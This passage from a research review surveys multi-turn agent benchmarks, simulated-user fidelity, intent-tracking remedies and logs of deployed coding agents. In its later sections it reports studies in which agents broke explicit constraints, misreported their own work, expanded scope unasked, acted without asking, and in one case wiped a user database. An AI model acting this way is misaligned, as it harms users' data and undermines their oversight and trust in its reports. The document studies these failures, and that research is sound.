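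*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varies how the user talks from one turn to the next, following patterns in 20,859 recorded coding sessions. The user may describe a problem clearly or vaguely, and may offer no explanation of its cause, a correct one, an irrelevant one or a wrong one. For example, a program might export dates a day early because it converts the time zone twice. A clear user reports that the dates are a day early, while a vague one says only that the export looks off. A user with a wrong explanation insists that the time zone is fine and blames the template.

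Eleven agents attempted 72 tasks. Fifty involve one bug and allow five turns, and the other 22 add a second, related bug and allow eight. The researchers ran tests after every turn. Their discounted score rewards speed by giving an agent that finishes at turn k of K a score of (K + 1 − k)/K, so fixing a single bug at the second of five turns scores 0.8. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit the code counts as half a turn, so asking a clarifying question lowers the score less than a failed repair does.

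| Model | Solved by turn 1 (%) | By turn 2 | By turn 4 | By turn 8 | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.391 |

Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, 23 compared with nine for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra had solved the most by the eighth. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single-turn test can't show how good an agent is at working with a user. However, only four tasks separated the top four agents at the end, and Fable also lost credit for tasks it refused to attempt. Claude Opus 5 had the best discounted score, but it may have had an advantage because it was one of the two models that played the user and judged the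 work.

On the 50 tasks with one bug, the researchers also tried a user who was always clear and right about the cause. Switching from this user to the changing one lowered GPT-6 Astra's discounted score from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi K3 did slightly better. The changing user wants the same working program throughout, though, and is only vague or mistaken about what is wrong with it. UserSWE therefore mainly tests how agents handle gradual disclosure and bad advice, with a further request in the 22 longer tasks.

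### How far simulated users resemble people

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated users. Two studies have replaced them with people on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must leave a database in exactly the right state.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five attempts. In every country, the agent also succeeded less often with people than with the simulated user on the easiest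 tasks.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated user were perfect. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task fails all five attempts about 17% of the time. Tasks that the researchers chose because the agent always failed would therefore tend to look easier on another try, and those where it always succeeded would tend to look harder. This effect explains the error on the moderately difficult tasks less well.

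The choice of user simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This nine-point difference is larger than many of the gaps that benchmarks report between agents. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were further from those for the African American Vernacular English speakers.

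Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 retail and airline tasks. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with a simulated user. Most simulators built on general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users produced lower rates, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions rather than greater realism.

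People were harder to work with than simulated users in several ways. They wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite much less often. Simulated users tended to supply all the details at once and to respond to trouble by calmly trying another approach. Instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but reduced its overall resemblance to people.

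The errors thus mostly make agents look too good, with the hardest tasks as the main exception. The size of the error is less certain because the people were acting out written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of 45 failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated users. A participant who forgets part of the script causes a failure on τ-bench, but a real customer who leaves something out may not want it. In the larger study, participants judged that 71% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded.

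Neither study tested how people change their minds, since the script set the goal. Simulated users may be especially unrealistic when goals change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, the simulated user has instructions to check what the agent has created and ask it to delete that before announcing a new goal. A real person who moves a dinner to Friday may never mention Thursday's reservation, because they expect the agent to cancel it.

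## Trials of restating, tracking and training as remedies

If agents fail because they lose track of what the user wants, reminding them of it should restore their performance. Several groups have tried this, and their results are also evidence of why agents fail.

### Recaps

The researchers who split tasks such as Jay's snowball problem into pieces also tried two kinds of recap. In one, the user ended the usual conversation with a message repeating every piece. In the other, each message revealed a new piece and repeated all the earlier ones. The table shows average scores over programming, database, mathematics and tool-calling tasks.

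| Model | Piece by piece | Turn-by-turn recap | Final recap | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 86.8 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss, while the turn-by-turn recap recovered 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Only the turn-by-turn version is realistic, because a program has no way to identify the user's last message in advance. The final recap also adds a message, which gives the model one more attempt, and the experiment counts the best attempt in a conversation. This extra attempt may explain part of the difference between the two versions, since the last message contains the whole task in both.

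*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* repeated the tests of both recaps with models that look up documents to answer questions. Restating the earlier messages recovered most or all of the loss. But the recap also served as the search query, so it may have helped the model find better documents as well as understand the question.

Repeating every message is safe only if the user never changes anything. Tack and colleagues tested two other recaps for users who do make changes, using GPT 5.5 on database questions. The first was a fixed reminder after each user message, telling the model to list all applicable conditions before answering. The second gave the model the true current intent at every turn, with outdated values already replaced. In the example about customers in Sokolov, this second recap restated the question and listed the three conditions still in force.

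Both recaps helped, and the true-intent recap helped more. After two task switches, GPT 5.5 answered 65% of the questions correctly without a recap and 75% with the true intent, compared with 80% in the single-turn condition. It stayed below 80% in every kind of dialogue tested. The remaining gap is only five questions out of 100, and part of it may come from wording, because the recap is awkwardly phrased ("Among the account opened, how many customers are there?") while the single-turn condition uses the original question.

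### Tracking the current requirements

A deployed agent has nobody to supply the true intent, so it has to work it out. Zhang and colleagues built an intent tracker for this purpose, called StateForge. It works in four steps:

1. After each user message, a language model updates a list of the current requirements by adding, replacing or deleting items.
2. It also deletes any conclusion that rested on a requirement the user has replaced or withdrawn. To make this possible, the list separates what the user stated from what follows from it.
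3. The program inserts the updated list after the old dialogue, just before the user's latest message. The old dialogue stays unchanged, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation.
4. The agent answers. A final check compares the answer with the required output format and can make the agent try again.

In the restaurant booking, the tracker should delete the vegan condition at turn 5, and the shortlist the agent based on it, so that the agent has to search again.

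Zhang and colleagues tested StateForge on the 125 IntentFlux tasks, using dialogues of medium difficulty and Qwen3.5-122B as the agent. They compared it with two existing systems that shorten the dialogue history. Deep Agents keeps a running summary, and OpenHarness compacts it in two phases.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Dialogue with a running summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| Dialogue, untreated | 0.367 |
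| Dialogue with compaction (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| Dialogue with StateForge | 0.467 |
| Dialogue with the true final intent supplied | 0.549 |
| Single-turn condition | 0.778 |

StateForge raised the score by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171), about a quarter of what the agent had lost. Shortening the history made little difference.

Other trials of summaries had similar results. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6% on tasks disclosed piece by piece, 54.7% with a summary, and 56.5% with Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later. Summaries may help little because a faithful summary of a conversation that has gone wrong still contains the error. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, a model told to summarise conversations faithfully did not point out a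 mistake by the assistant in any of 340 summaries.

StateForge makes extra model calls, so its gain might come from the additional computation rather than the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran it alongside two ordinary recaps that used as many calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428, while the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441. These differences are well within chance, so the experiment doesn't show that StateForge works better than a recap that uses as much computation. StateForge's score also fell by 0.039 between the two runs, more than either difference.

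The quality of the tracker matters more clearly. The tracker in these tests was as large as the agent, with 122 billion parameters. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker, the agent scored 0.399, which was not significantly lower. But with trackers of 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.312 and 0.156, less than it had scored in the first run without a tracker. An agent that receives a wrong list just before it answers may follow the list even if the dialogue contradicts it.

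### Whether knowing the intent is enough

Supplying the true intent raised the agent's score from 0.367 to 0.549. This closed less than half of the gap to its single-turn score, so even a perfect tracker would not have recovered most of the loss.

This result suggests that inferring the user's intent is only part of the problem. A better tracker alone would not be enough while the old dialogue remains in the agent's context, whether the agent misread the supplied intent or carried it out badly.

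Supplying the intent late may explain part of the remaining loss. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the true intent only before the final answer, so any mistakes in its earlier replies were still in the dialogue. Tack and colleagues restated the intent at every turn, which could prevent some of those mistakes, and recovered 10 of the 15 points lost after task switches. However, they also used a different model, tasks and dialogues.

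Zhang and colleagues' own test with simulated delivery, shopping and travel services had the opposite result. Supplying the true intent after a change of mind raised the agent's partial-credit score from 0.594 to 0.764, above the 0.697 it scored in the single-turn condition. The share of tasks with full marks rose from 19% to 31%. Once the agent had a clear statement of what the user wanted, the old dialogue did no visible harm. That statement may have been easier to follow than the single-turn request. How much a recap can achieve therefore depends on the task.

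Removing the old dialogue tests its effect more directly. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied conversations in which pressure to accept a false claim had changed a model's answers to factual questions. When the user retracted the claim, the answers returned to normal in only two of the 14 combinations of model and question set tested. Deleting the misleading part of the conversation worked in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11. A false claim differs from an outdated requirement, but here too something the user had taken back continued to influence the model.

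*Agentic Context Management* made a closer comparison on tasks revealed piece by piece. A second language model, the analyser, wrote a complete request from the user's messages, then noted where the assistant's earlier answers had gone right or wrong. The researchers either added this analysis to the old dialogue or replaced the dialogue with the request and the correct earlier work. The table shows average scores over four kinds of task, selected because models often failed them.

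| Model | No help | Analysis added to the dialogue | Dialogue replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.4 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Both treatments helped considerably, and removing the old dialogue added at most 1.4 points. In a smaller trial with GPT-5-mini, removing it raised the database score from 32% to 48% but lowered the mathematics score from 80% to 75%. The old dialogue did much less harm in the larger trial than Zhang and colleagues' results might suggest. One possible reason is that the analysis identified which of the model's earlier answers were wrong, which a list of current requirements does not do. The users in these tasks also never changed their minds, so the dialogues contained fewer outdated requirements.

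### Rewriting the conversation as one request

*Intent Mismatch* proposes a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model that does the task sees only this request. To prepare the mediator, the researchers took five examples of each kind of task and paired each example's failed conversation with the single message that had worked. Another language model compared these pairs and wrote general rules for rewriting, such as gathering every detail the user gave and ignoring the assistant's replies.

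The table gives average scores on programming, database, tool-calling and mathematics tasks. (The paper gives 92.7 as GPT-5.2's single-message average, but the four task scores average 91.1.)

| Model | Piece by piece | With mediator | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 |

The mediator recovered 57–62% of the loss for each model. It helped most with tool calls, where GPT-5.2's score rose from 35.6% to 76.2%.

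The paper attributes this success to the mediator's knowledge of how a particular user expresses themselves. But the published rules describe how to combine scattered details and would suit almost any user. Because the mediator both states the intent clearly and hides the old dialogue, its success can't show which of the two helped, or that misunderstood intent was the only cause of the failures.

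The agent may also be unable to detect a mediator's errors. The mediator is prompted to write the request in the first person, as if it came directly from the user, so the agent has no sign that another model reconstructed it. If the mediator wrongly keeps the vegan condition in the dinner request, the agent will book Casa Nina and can't notice the mistake, because it never sees the message in which the user dropped the condition.

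The same thing can happen when the user leaves something out. At turn 6, a mediator that has to produce a complete request may fill in the missing number of guests, and the agent then has no reason to ask. Showing the user the rewritten request before a consequential action would catch some of these errors but would take the user some time.

The agent's earlier mistakes can also mislead the model that rewrites the request. In *Agentic Context Management*, this model, the analyser, at first worked from the user's messages alone. When it was also given the assistant's replies, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% in database tasks. In mathematics and programming, this was worse than having no analyser. These were small single trials, but the drops are large. Instructing the analyser to rely only on what the user had stated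 did not solve the problem.

Leaving out the agent's messages causes other problems. The user's phrase "the Italian place" refers to a list the agent wrote, so a tracker or mediator that sees only the user's messages can't tell which restaurants are possible. *ERGO* (2025) has the same weakness because it rebuilds the prompt from the user's messages whenever the model becomes unusually uncertain about its next words. *ERGO* reports a 56.6% improvement over the untreated conversation, but acknowledges that leaving out the assistant's messages may discard important context.

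The problem is more serious for agents that use tools. *Agentic Context Management* also reports a test on 19 customer-service tasks in which the agent had to diagnose a telephone fault. Deleting all of the agent's earlier messages also removed the results of its checks. The agent then repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps, and all three models scored zero.

| Model | Full history | Analysis added | Dialogue replaced | Agent's messages deleted |
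|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 | 0 |

The method that replaced the dialogue avoided this collapse because it kept a record of the tool results. But none of the treatments performed better than the untouched history, and adding the analysis made every model significantly worse. The same methods had helped considerably with text tasks, so developers can't assume that a remedy tested on written answers will also help an agent that acts. These tasks were not designed to include a change of mind, however.

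### Training on conversations

Training changes the model itself, so it avoids the extra model calls that trackers and mediators make whenever someone uses the agent. Chen and colleagues developed a training method called Intent-OPSD, which uses two copies of the same model. The "student" reads the whole dialogue, while the "teacher" reads only a single message stating the current task. This is the original task if the user rejected a proposed change, or the revised task if the user accepted it.

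The student writes an answer. At each step of that answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It then adjusts the student to reduce the average difference:

loss = (1/n) Σ JS(student's probabilities at token i, teacher's probabilities at token i)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In the onion task, if the student starts its calculation with the rejected "2", the teacher, which was given only the number four, assigns "2" a low probability. Training therefore makes the student less likely to write "2" there. The student does not need the teacher after training.

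Intent-OPSD raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learned to reproduce the teacher's correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each kind of dialogue.

| Dialogue | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
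| No event | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Neutral clarification | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Proposal accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Proposal rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

The largest gain came in dialogues where nobody proposed a change, which widened the gap between those dialogues and ones with a rejected proposal from about 15 points to 21. Intent-OPSD therefore seems to have taught the models mainly to combine scattered details, and only partly to ignore what the user had rejected. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dialogues with a rejected proposal fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

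Accuracy rose by 21.5 points on tool calls but by only about two points on programming. Even after training, the models solved far fewer tasks in dialogues than the roughly 85% they had solved from a single message. Chen and colleagues trained the models separately for each kind of task, so the results don't show how well the training would transfer to other kinds.

Other training methods use a similar teacher but focus on gradual disclosure. *Found in Conversation* trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. The first taught it to wait or ask, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 44.7% to 55.6%. The second trained it to match the final answers it would give if it received the whole task in a single message, and accuracy rose to 71.7%. Learning to wait therefore accounts for less than half of the gain, and possibly much less, because the first stage also trained the model on correct final answers.

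Across five models, the method brought accuracy on mathematics problems given piecemeal over a conversation to 92–100% of the models' original accuracy on problems given in a single message. Simply instructing the models to wait had little effect or made them worse. When a simulated user stated false values and later corrected them in a preliminary test, the trained Llama model did about as well as it had with a consistent user. Performance on complete requests fell by at most 4.4 points for models with at least 7 billion parameters, but by up to 7.6 points for the smallest model, which had 3 billion.

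*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trained the replies before the final one. For these, the teacher saw the user's messages but none of the assistant's earlier replies, so it couldn't repeat their mistakes. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in piecemeal conversations from 52.8% to 66.1%. On complete requests, no task score changed by more than 2.3 points. The gain fits the idea that models' own earlier replies mislead them, but the method also trained the final answer on a complete statement of the task, which would help even if the earlier replies did no harm.

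Zhang and colleagues used training to make StateForge cheaper in two ways. They first trained only the 2-billion-parameter tracker, leaving the large agent unchanged, which raised the score from 0.266 to 0.445. The paper compares this with 0.428 for the 122-billion-parameter tracker, but is inconsistent about whether the two tests used the same scoring. The gain from training is large enough to suggest that a small model can learn to track requirements.

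They also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to track requirements in its own reasoning, using examples in which a teacher model updated the requirements explicitly. Its score on dialogues with changes rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without a separate tracker, but its score on the same tasks given in a single message fell from 0.745 to 0.718. If these figures held in ordinary use, the training would raise the average score as long as more than about one task in seven involved such changes.

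## Records of deployed agents and reports from their users

Records of real use give some idea of how often people change their minds, which experiments with simulated users can't show because the experimenters set that rate themselves. Most public records come from programming, because some developers publish their conversations with coding agents alongside their code.

### How requests develop

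*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into code editors. The developers had saved these conversations in public repositories during their own work. GPT-5 mini gave each of the developers' 74,998 messages one or more labels describing its purpose.

Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something new. Adjustments or refinements to existing code made up 24.8%, and 7.2% redirected the assistant after it had produced working code that didn't do what the developer meant. Allowing for overlap, about 29% of messages fell into at least one of these last two groups. The researchers conclude that developers specify a task gradually instead of describing it completely at the start.

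The counts only partly support this, because the assistant's mistakes can lead to many adjustments even when the request was complete. The labels also don't separate gradual disclosure from intent drift. A developer who asks to return to an earlier software library ("Can we convert back to cmdliner?") has changed their mind, while one who asks for a different colour may have wanted that colour from the start.

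Gradual refinement was also concentrated in the longer sessions. The developer wrote at most three messages in 58% of sessions, and these contained relatively more requests for something new. The other 42% of sessions accounted for at least 73% of all messages, and messages redirecting the assistant were more than twice as common in them.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) measured more directly how much an opening request leaves out. For each of 58 recorded coding sessions, language models listed what the user wanted and the user's criteria for accepting or rejecting the work. In 32 sessions, the opening request stated at most two of these criteria. In 23 sessions, the user made a request only after a particular situation arose, such as a failed test. Asking at the start probably would not have revealed such a request, because the user hadn't thought of it yet. The 58 sessions may have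 had more problems than usual, because the researchers chose only sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did.

Kim and colleagues also replayed the sessions with five models and a simulated user. When the opening request was detailed, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. When it was brief, the two swapped places. The rankings are uncertain because each model attempted each session only once, but they suggest that the agent that does best on a test with complete requests may not be the one that handles incomplete requests best.

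*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) looked at how users behave over a whole session. Its dataset was first released in April 2026, and by September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code.

A language model classified each session by the user's dominant behaviour. Most commonly, the user kept a stable goal and made precise corrections to the agent's work. Other users gave vague requests and left the decisions to the agent. Users who mainly changed their goals accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the other sessions. One of these users first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

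More sessions than this probably contain a change of mind, because each session received only one label. The figures are also rough, because the model's label matched the human label in only 69 of 100 test sessions. Errors could easily distort the size of a small category.

### How often users step in and agents ask

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in about 46%, objected after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. In one session, the user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

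The 46% is not an error rate, because the objections include bug reports and the labelling instructions also count users who change direction, such as by saying "on second thought, skip the tests". An agent could therefore do exactly what the user asked and still draw an "objection". The classifier also disagreed with human labels in about a fifth of test cases, even when it only had to decide whether a message was an objection.

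Most sessions went reasonably well despite the objections. Another language model rated their success out of 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. However, the dataset leaves out sessions in which the user gave up without committing any code. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

Users often interrupt when the agent presents its plan. The tool call for leaving planning mode accounts for 0.1% of all calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. The agent has not yet changed any code at that point, so a misunderstanding is easy to correct.

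Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a broader group because the company can analyse unpublished Claude Code sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, so they may have interrupted instead of checking every action in advance.

The table gives the most common reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

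| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
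| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude itself assigned these reasons, and the researchers could not check the conversations because of privacy rules. The 13% may understate how often Claude tries to resolve an unclear request, because offering a choice of approaches can serve the same purpose.

If users interrupt in 5–9% of turns and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, users interrupt to change the requirements in roughly one turn in 220 to 400. These interruptions are a small part of all changes of mind, because a user can also wait for the agent to finish and then write a new message.

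Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in *SWE-chat*. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarifying question uses a special tool that lists options for the user, so they may not count questions asked in ordinary text. Anthropic's list of reasons Claude stopped also includes requests for test results and passwords, which have little to do with what the user wants.

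People now supervise Claude Code differently than they did when Anthropic collected these figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so users no longer have to approve each action. Such a check may well allow a harmless edit that the user didn't want. Users who previously read each proposed action now have fewer chances to notice a mistaken goal before the agent acts on it.

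### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *Programming by Chat*, examines what the objections were about. It combines 14,789 sessions, gathered in the same way as in the earlier paper, with 5,785 from the early *SWE-chat* data. The resulting 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories and include both editor assistants and command-line agents. The main studies of coding sessions therefore share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

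In the study, an episode counts as "misalignment" if the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer then corrects it or objects. GPT-5.4 read whole sessions and extracted candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected 46% of them, often because the developer had not objected or because the claim depended on actions missing from the log.

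This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode. In a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' consensus 84% of the time for the kind of failure, 72% for the cause, and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts themselves initially agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

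The table shows the percentage of episodes with each kind of failure. An episode can have more than one.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
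| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

An underspecified instruction was a cause of 44% of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer. In one, a developer working on a web page asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the reader scrolled and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. The request could have meant either scrolling or separate pages, and the agent chose scrolling without asking.

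Another agent mistook a question for an instruction. A developer asked why one slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed the landscape format was a mistake and changed the slide, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

Many of the constraints that agents broke were clear instructions. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to make a minimal change to a database, and the agents did otherwise. The researchers attribute 74% of these episodes to "instruction-following failure", but they use this label only when no more specific cause applies, so it explains little. Some agents may have lost track of the instruction in a long conversation, and others may have followed an older, conflicting one.

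None of the categories isolates stale-intent errors. The closest is "context loss", a cause of 4.3% of episodes, in which the agent fails to carry forward an earlier decision. In one example, an agent goes back to a previous design of the user interface, which is a stale-intent error if the developer had replaced that design. The category also includes the opposite error, forgetting a requirement that still applies, as when an agent deletes a file the developer had asked it to keep.

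The damage was usually small. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.4% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted to let people log in without passwords, but the agent's configuration change wiped out existing user data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the user database again.

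The severity labels are the least reliable, so these percentages are approximate. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. The two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had caused slight damage or only made extra work for the developer.

The developer usually had to step in to get the problem fixed. Only 9% of episodes (1,504) had a visible resolution, partly because people tend to report failures more than they confirm successes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The agent fixed it on its own initiative in 3.0%, and the developer took over in the other 5.5%. The study includes an episode only if the developer objected, so it leaves out mistakes that an agent noticed and corrected first. The 3.0% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents correct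 themselves.

Episodes per turn fell from February 2025 to April 2026. Better models may explain much of this, but command-line sessions also became more common, and they have fewer episodes per turn than editor sessions (0.051 compared with 0.132). Broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. The share involving misread intent showed no clear trend within either kind of tool.

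The rate of 0.051 is about a ninth of the 46% of turns that drew an objection in *SWE-chat*, even though the two studies share some sessions, because they count different things. Tang and colleagues count only episodes with clear evidence that the agent departed from the developer's wishes, and one episode can include several objections, whereas Baumann and colleagues count every bug report and change of direction.

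### What users report and how they judge it

Users' own reports can reveal failures they never objected to in the logged conversation. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected, with 6,623 separate failures among them. In a test on 95 posts, the model's labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

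The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories. Seven of them bear on mistaken goals or on whether to ask:

| Category | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected steps or an accepted plan | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 7.5% |
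| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Makes a plan that doesn't fit the task | 1.8% |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should proceed | 1.2% |
| Environment adaptation failure | Keeps a plan that events have made obsolete | 0.5% |

Stale-intent errors have no category here either. The closest is the last row, but it covers changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a restaurant closing early, not changes in what the user wants. If an agent booked Thursday after the user had moved the dinner to Friday, the classifier might label this an instruction violation.

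Complaints about agents that failed to ask were more than three times as common as complaints about agents that asked too much. Needless questions may not be rarer, though, because people choose what to post about, and an agent that deletes files without permission is more likely to prompt an angry post than one that asks a tedious question. Mittal and colleagues use the posts to find out what kinds of failure exist, not how common each one is.

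Their survey shows why this caution is needed. They asked 73 people, most of them frequent users of agents, to recall a time when an agent had failed their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure. The participants then read short scenarios based on the Reddit posts, and each category was familiar to at least one of them. The categories that the most participants had experienced were not the most common ones on Reddit, and the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero (0.03).

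Participants also rated how serious each category of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious categories to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings across the 23 categories. The categories they considered both serious and hard to notice included acting without asking and giving sub-agents more work or authority than the user had allowed.

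Part of this pattern may arise because most people who rated the rare failures had never seen one and had to imagine it. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible, so rare failures would tend to be rated as more serious and harder to notice. Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters.

"Adherence failures", which include instruction violations and departures from a plan, fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions while users gave them larger tasks. But over much of the same period, broken constraints became a larger share of the episodes Tang and colleagues found.

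Both results can be true because each is a share of a different total. Reddit users increasingly complained about agents that kept running without progress or used too many resources, which lowers the share of complaints about broken instructions even if the number of broken instructions stays the same. In the coding sessions, faulty code became a smaller part of the total, which raises the share of broken constraints. Neither trend shows whether agents break a given instruction more or less often than before.

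### Changes of mind in the laboratory and in use

Many of the experiments focus on users who change their minds, sometimes several times in one conversation, as in IntentFlux. Judging by the records, such conversations are unusual in programming, where only a small minority of users mainly change their goals. Incomplete requests seem to be more common, so experiments in which users make ambiguous requests or reveal details gradually are probably closer to ordinary use.

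The most frequent problem in the coding sessions was that agents broke explicit constraints, which can happen even when the user has not changed their mind. Myung's experiment is closer to this problem, since its models broke a rule that the user had never withdrawn. An agent that gave old instructions less weight to avoid stale-intent errors might break even more constraints that still apply.

But the low counts don't show that revisions are harmless, because small revisions are easy to mistake for refinements and a failure appears in the session logs only if the user comments on it. Tang and colleagues point out that developers can silently reject an agent's work or fix the code by hand. Users may also miss an error, such as a leftover price limit that hides restaurants they would now accept.

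People who use agents for work other than coding may also behave differently. Software work accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and logs of coding sessions don't cover the rest. Programmers can run tests and restore earlier versions of their code, so they may be more willing to make a vague request than someone booking a flight.

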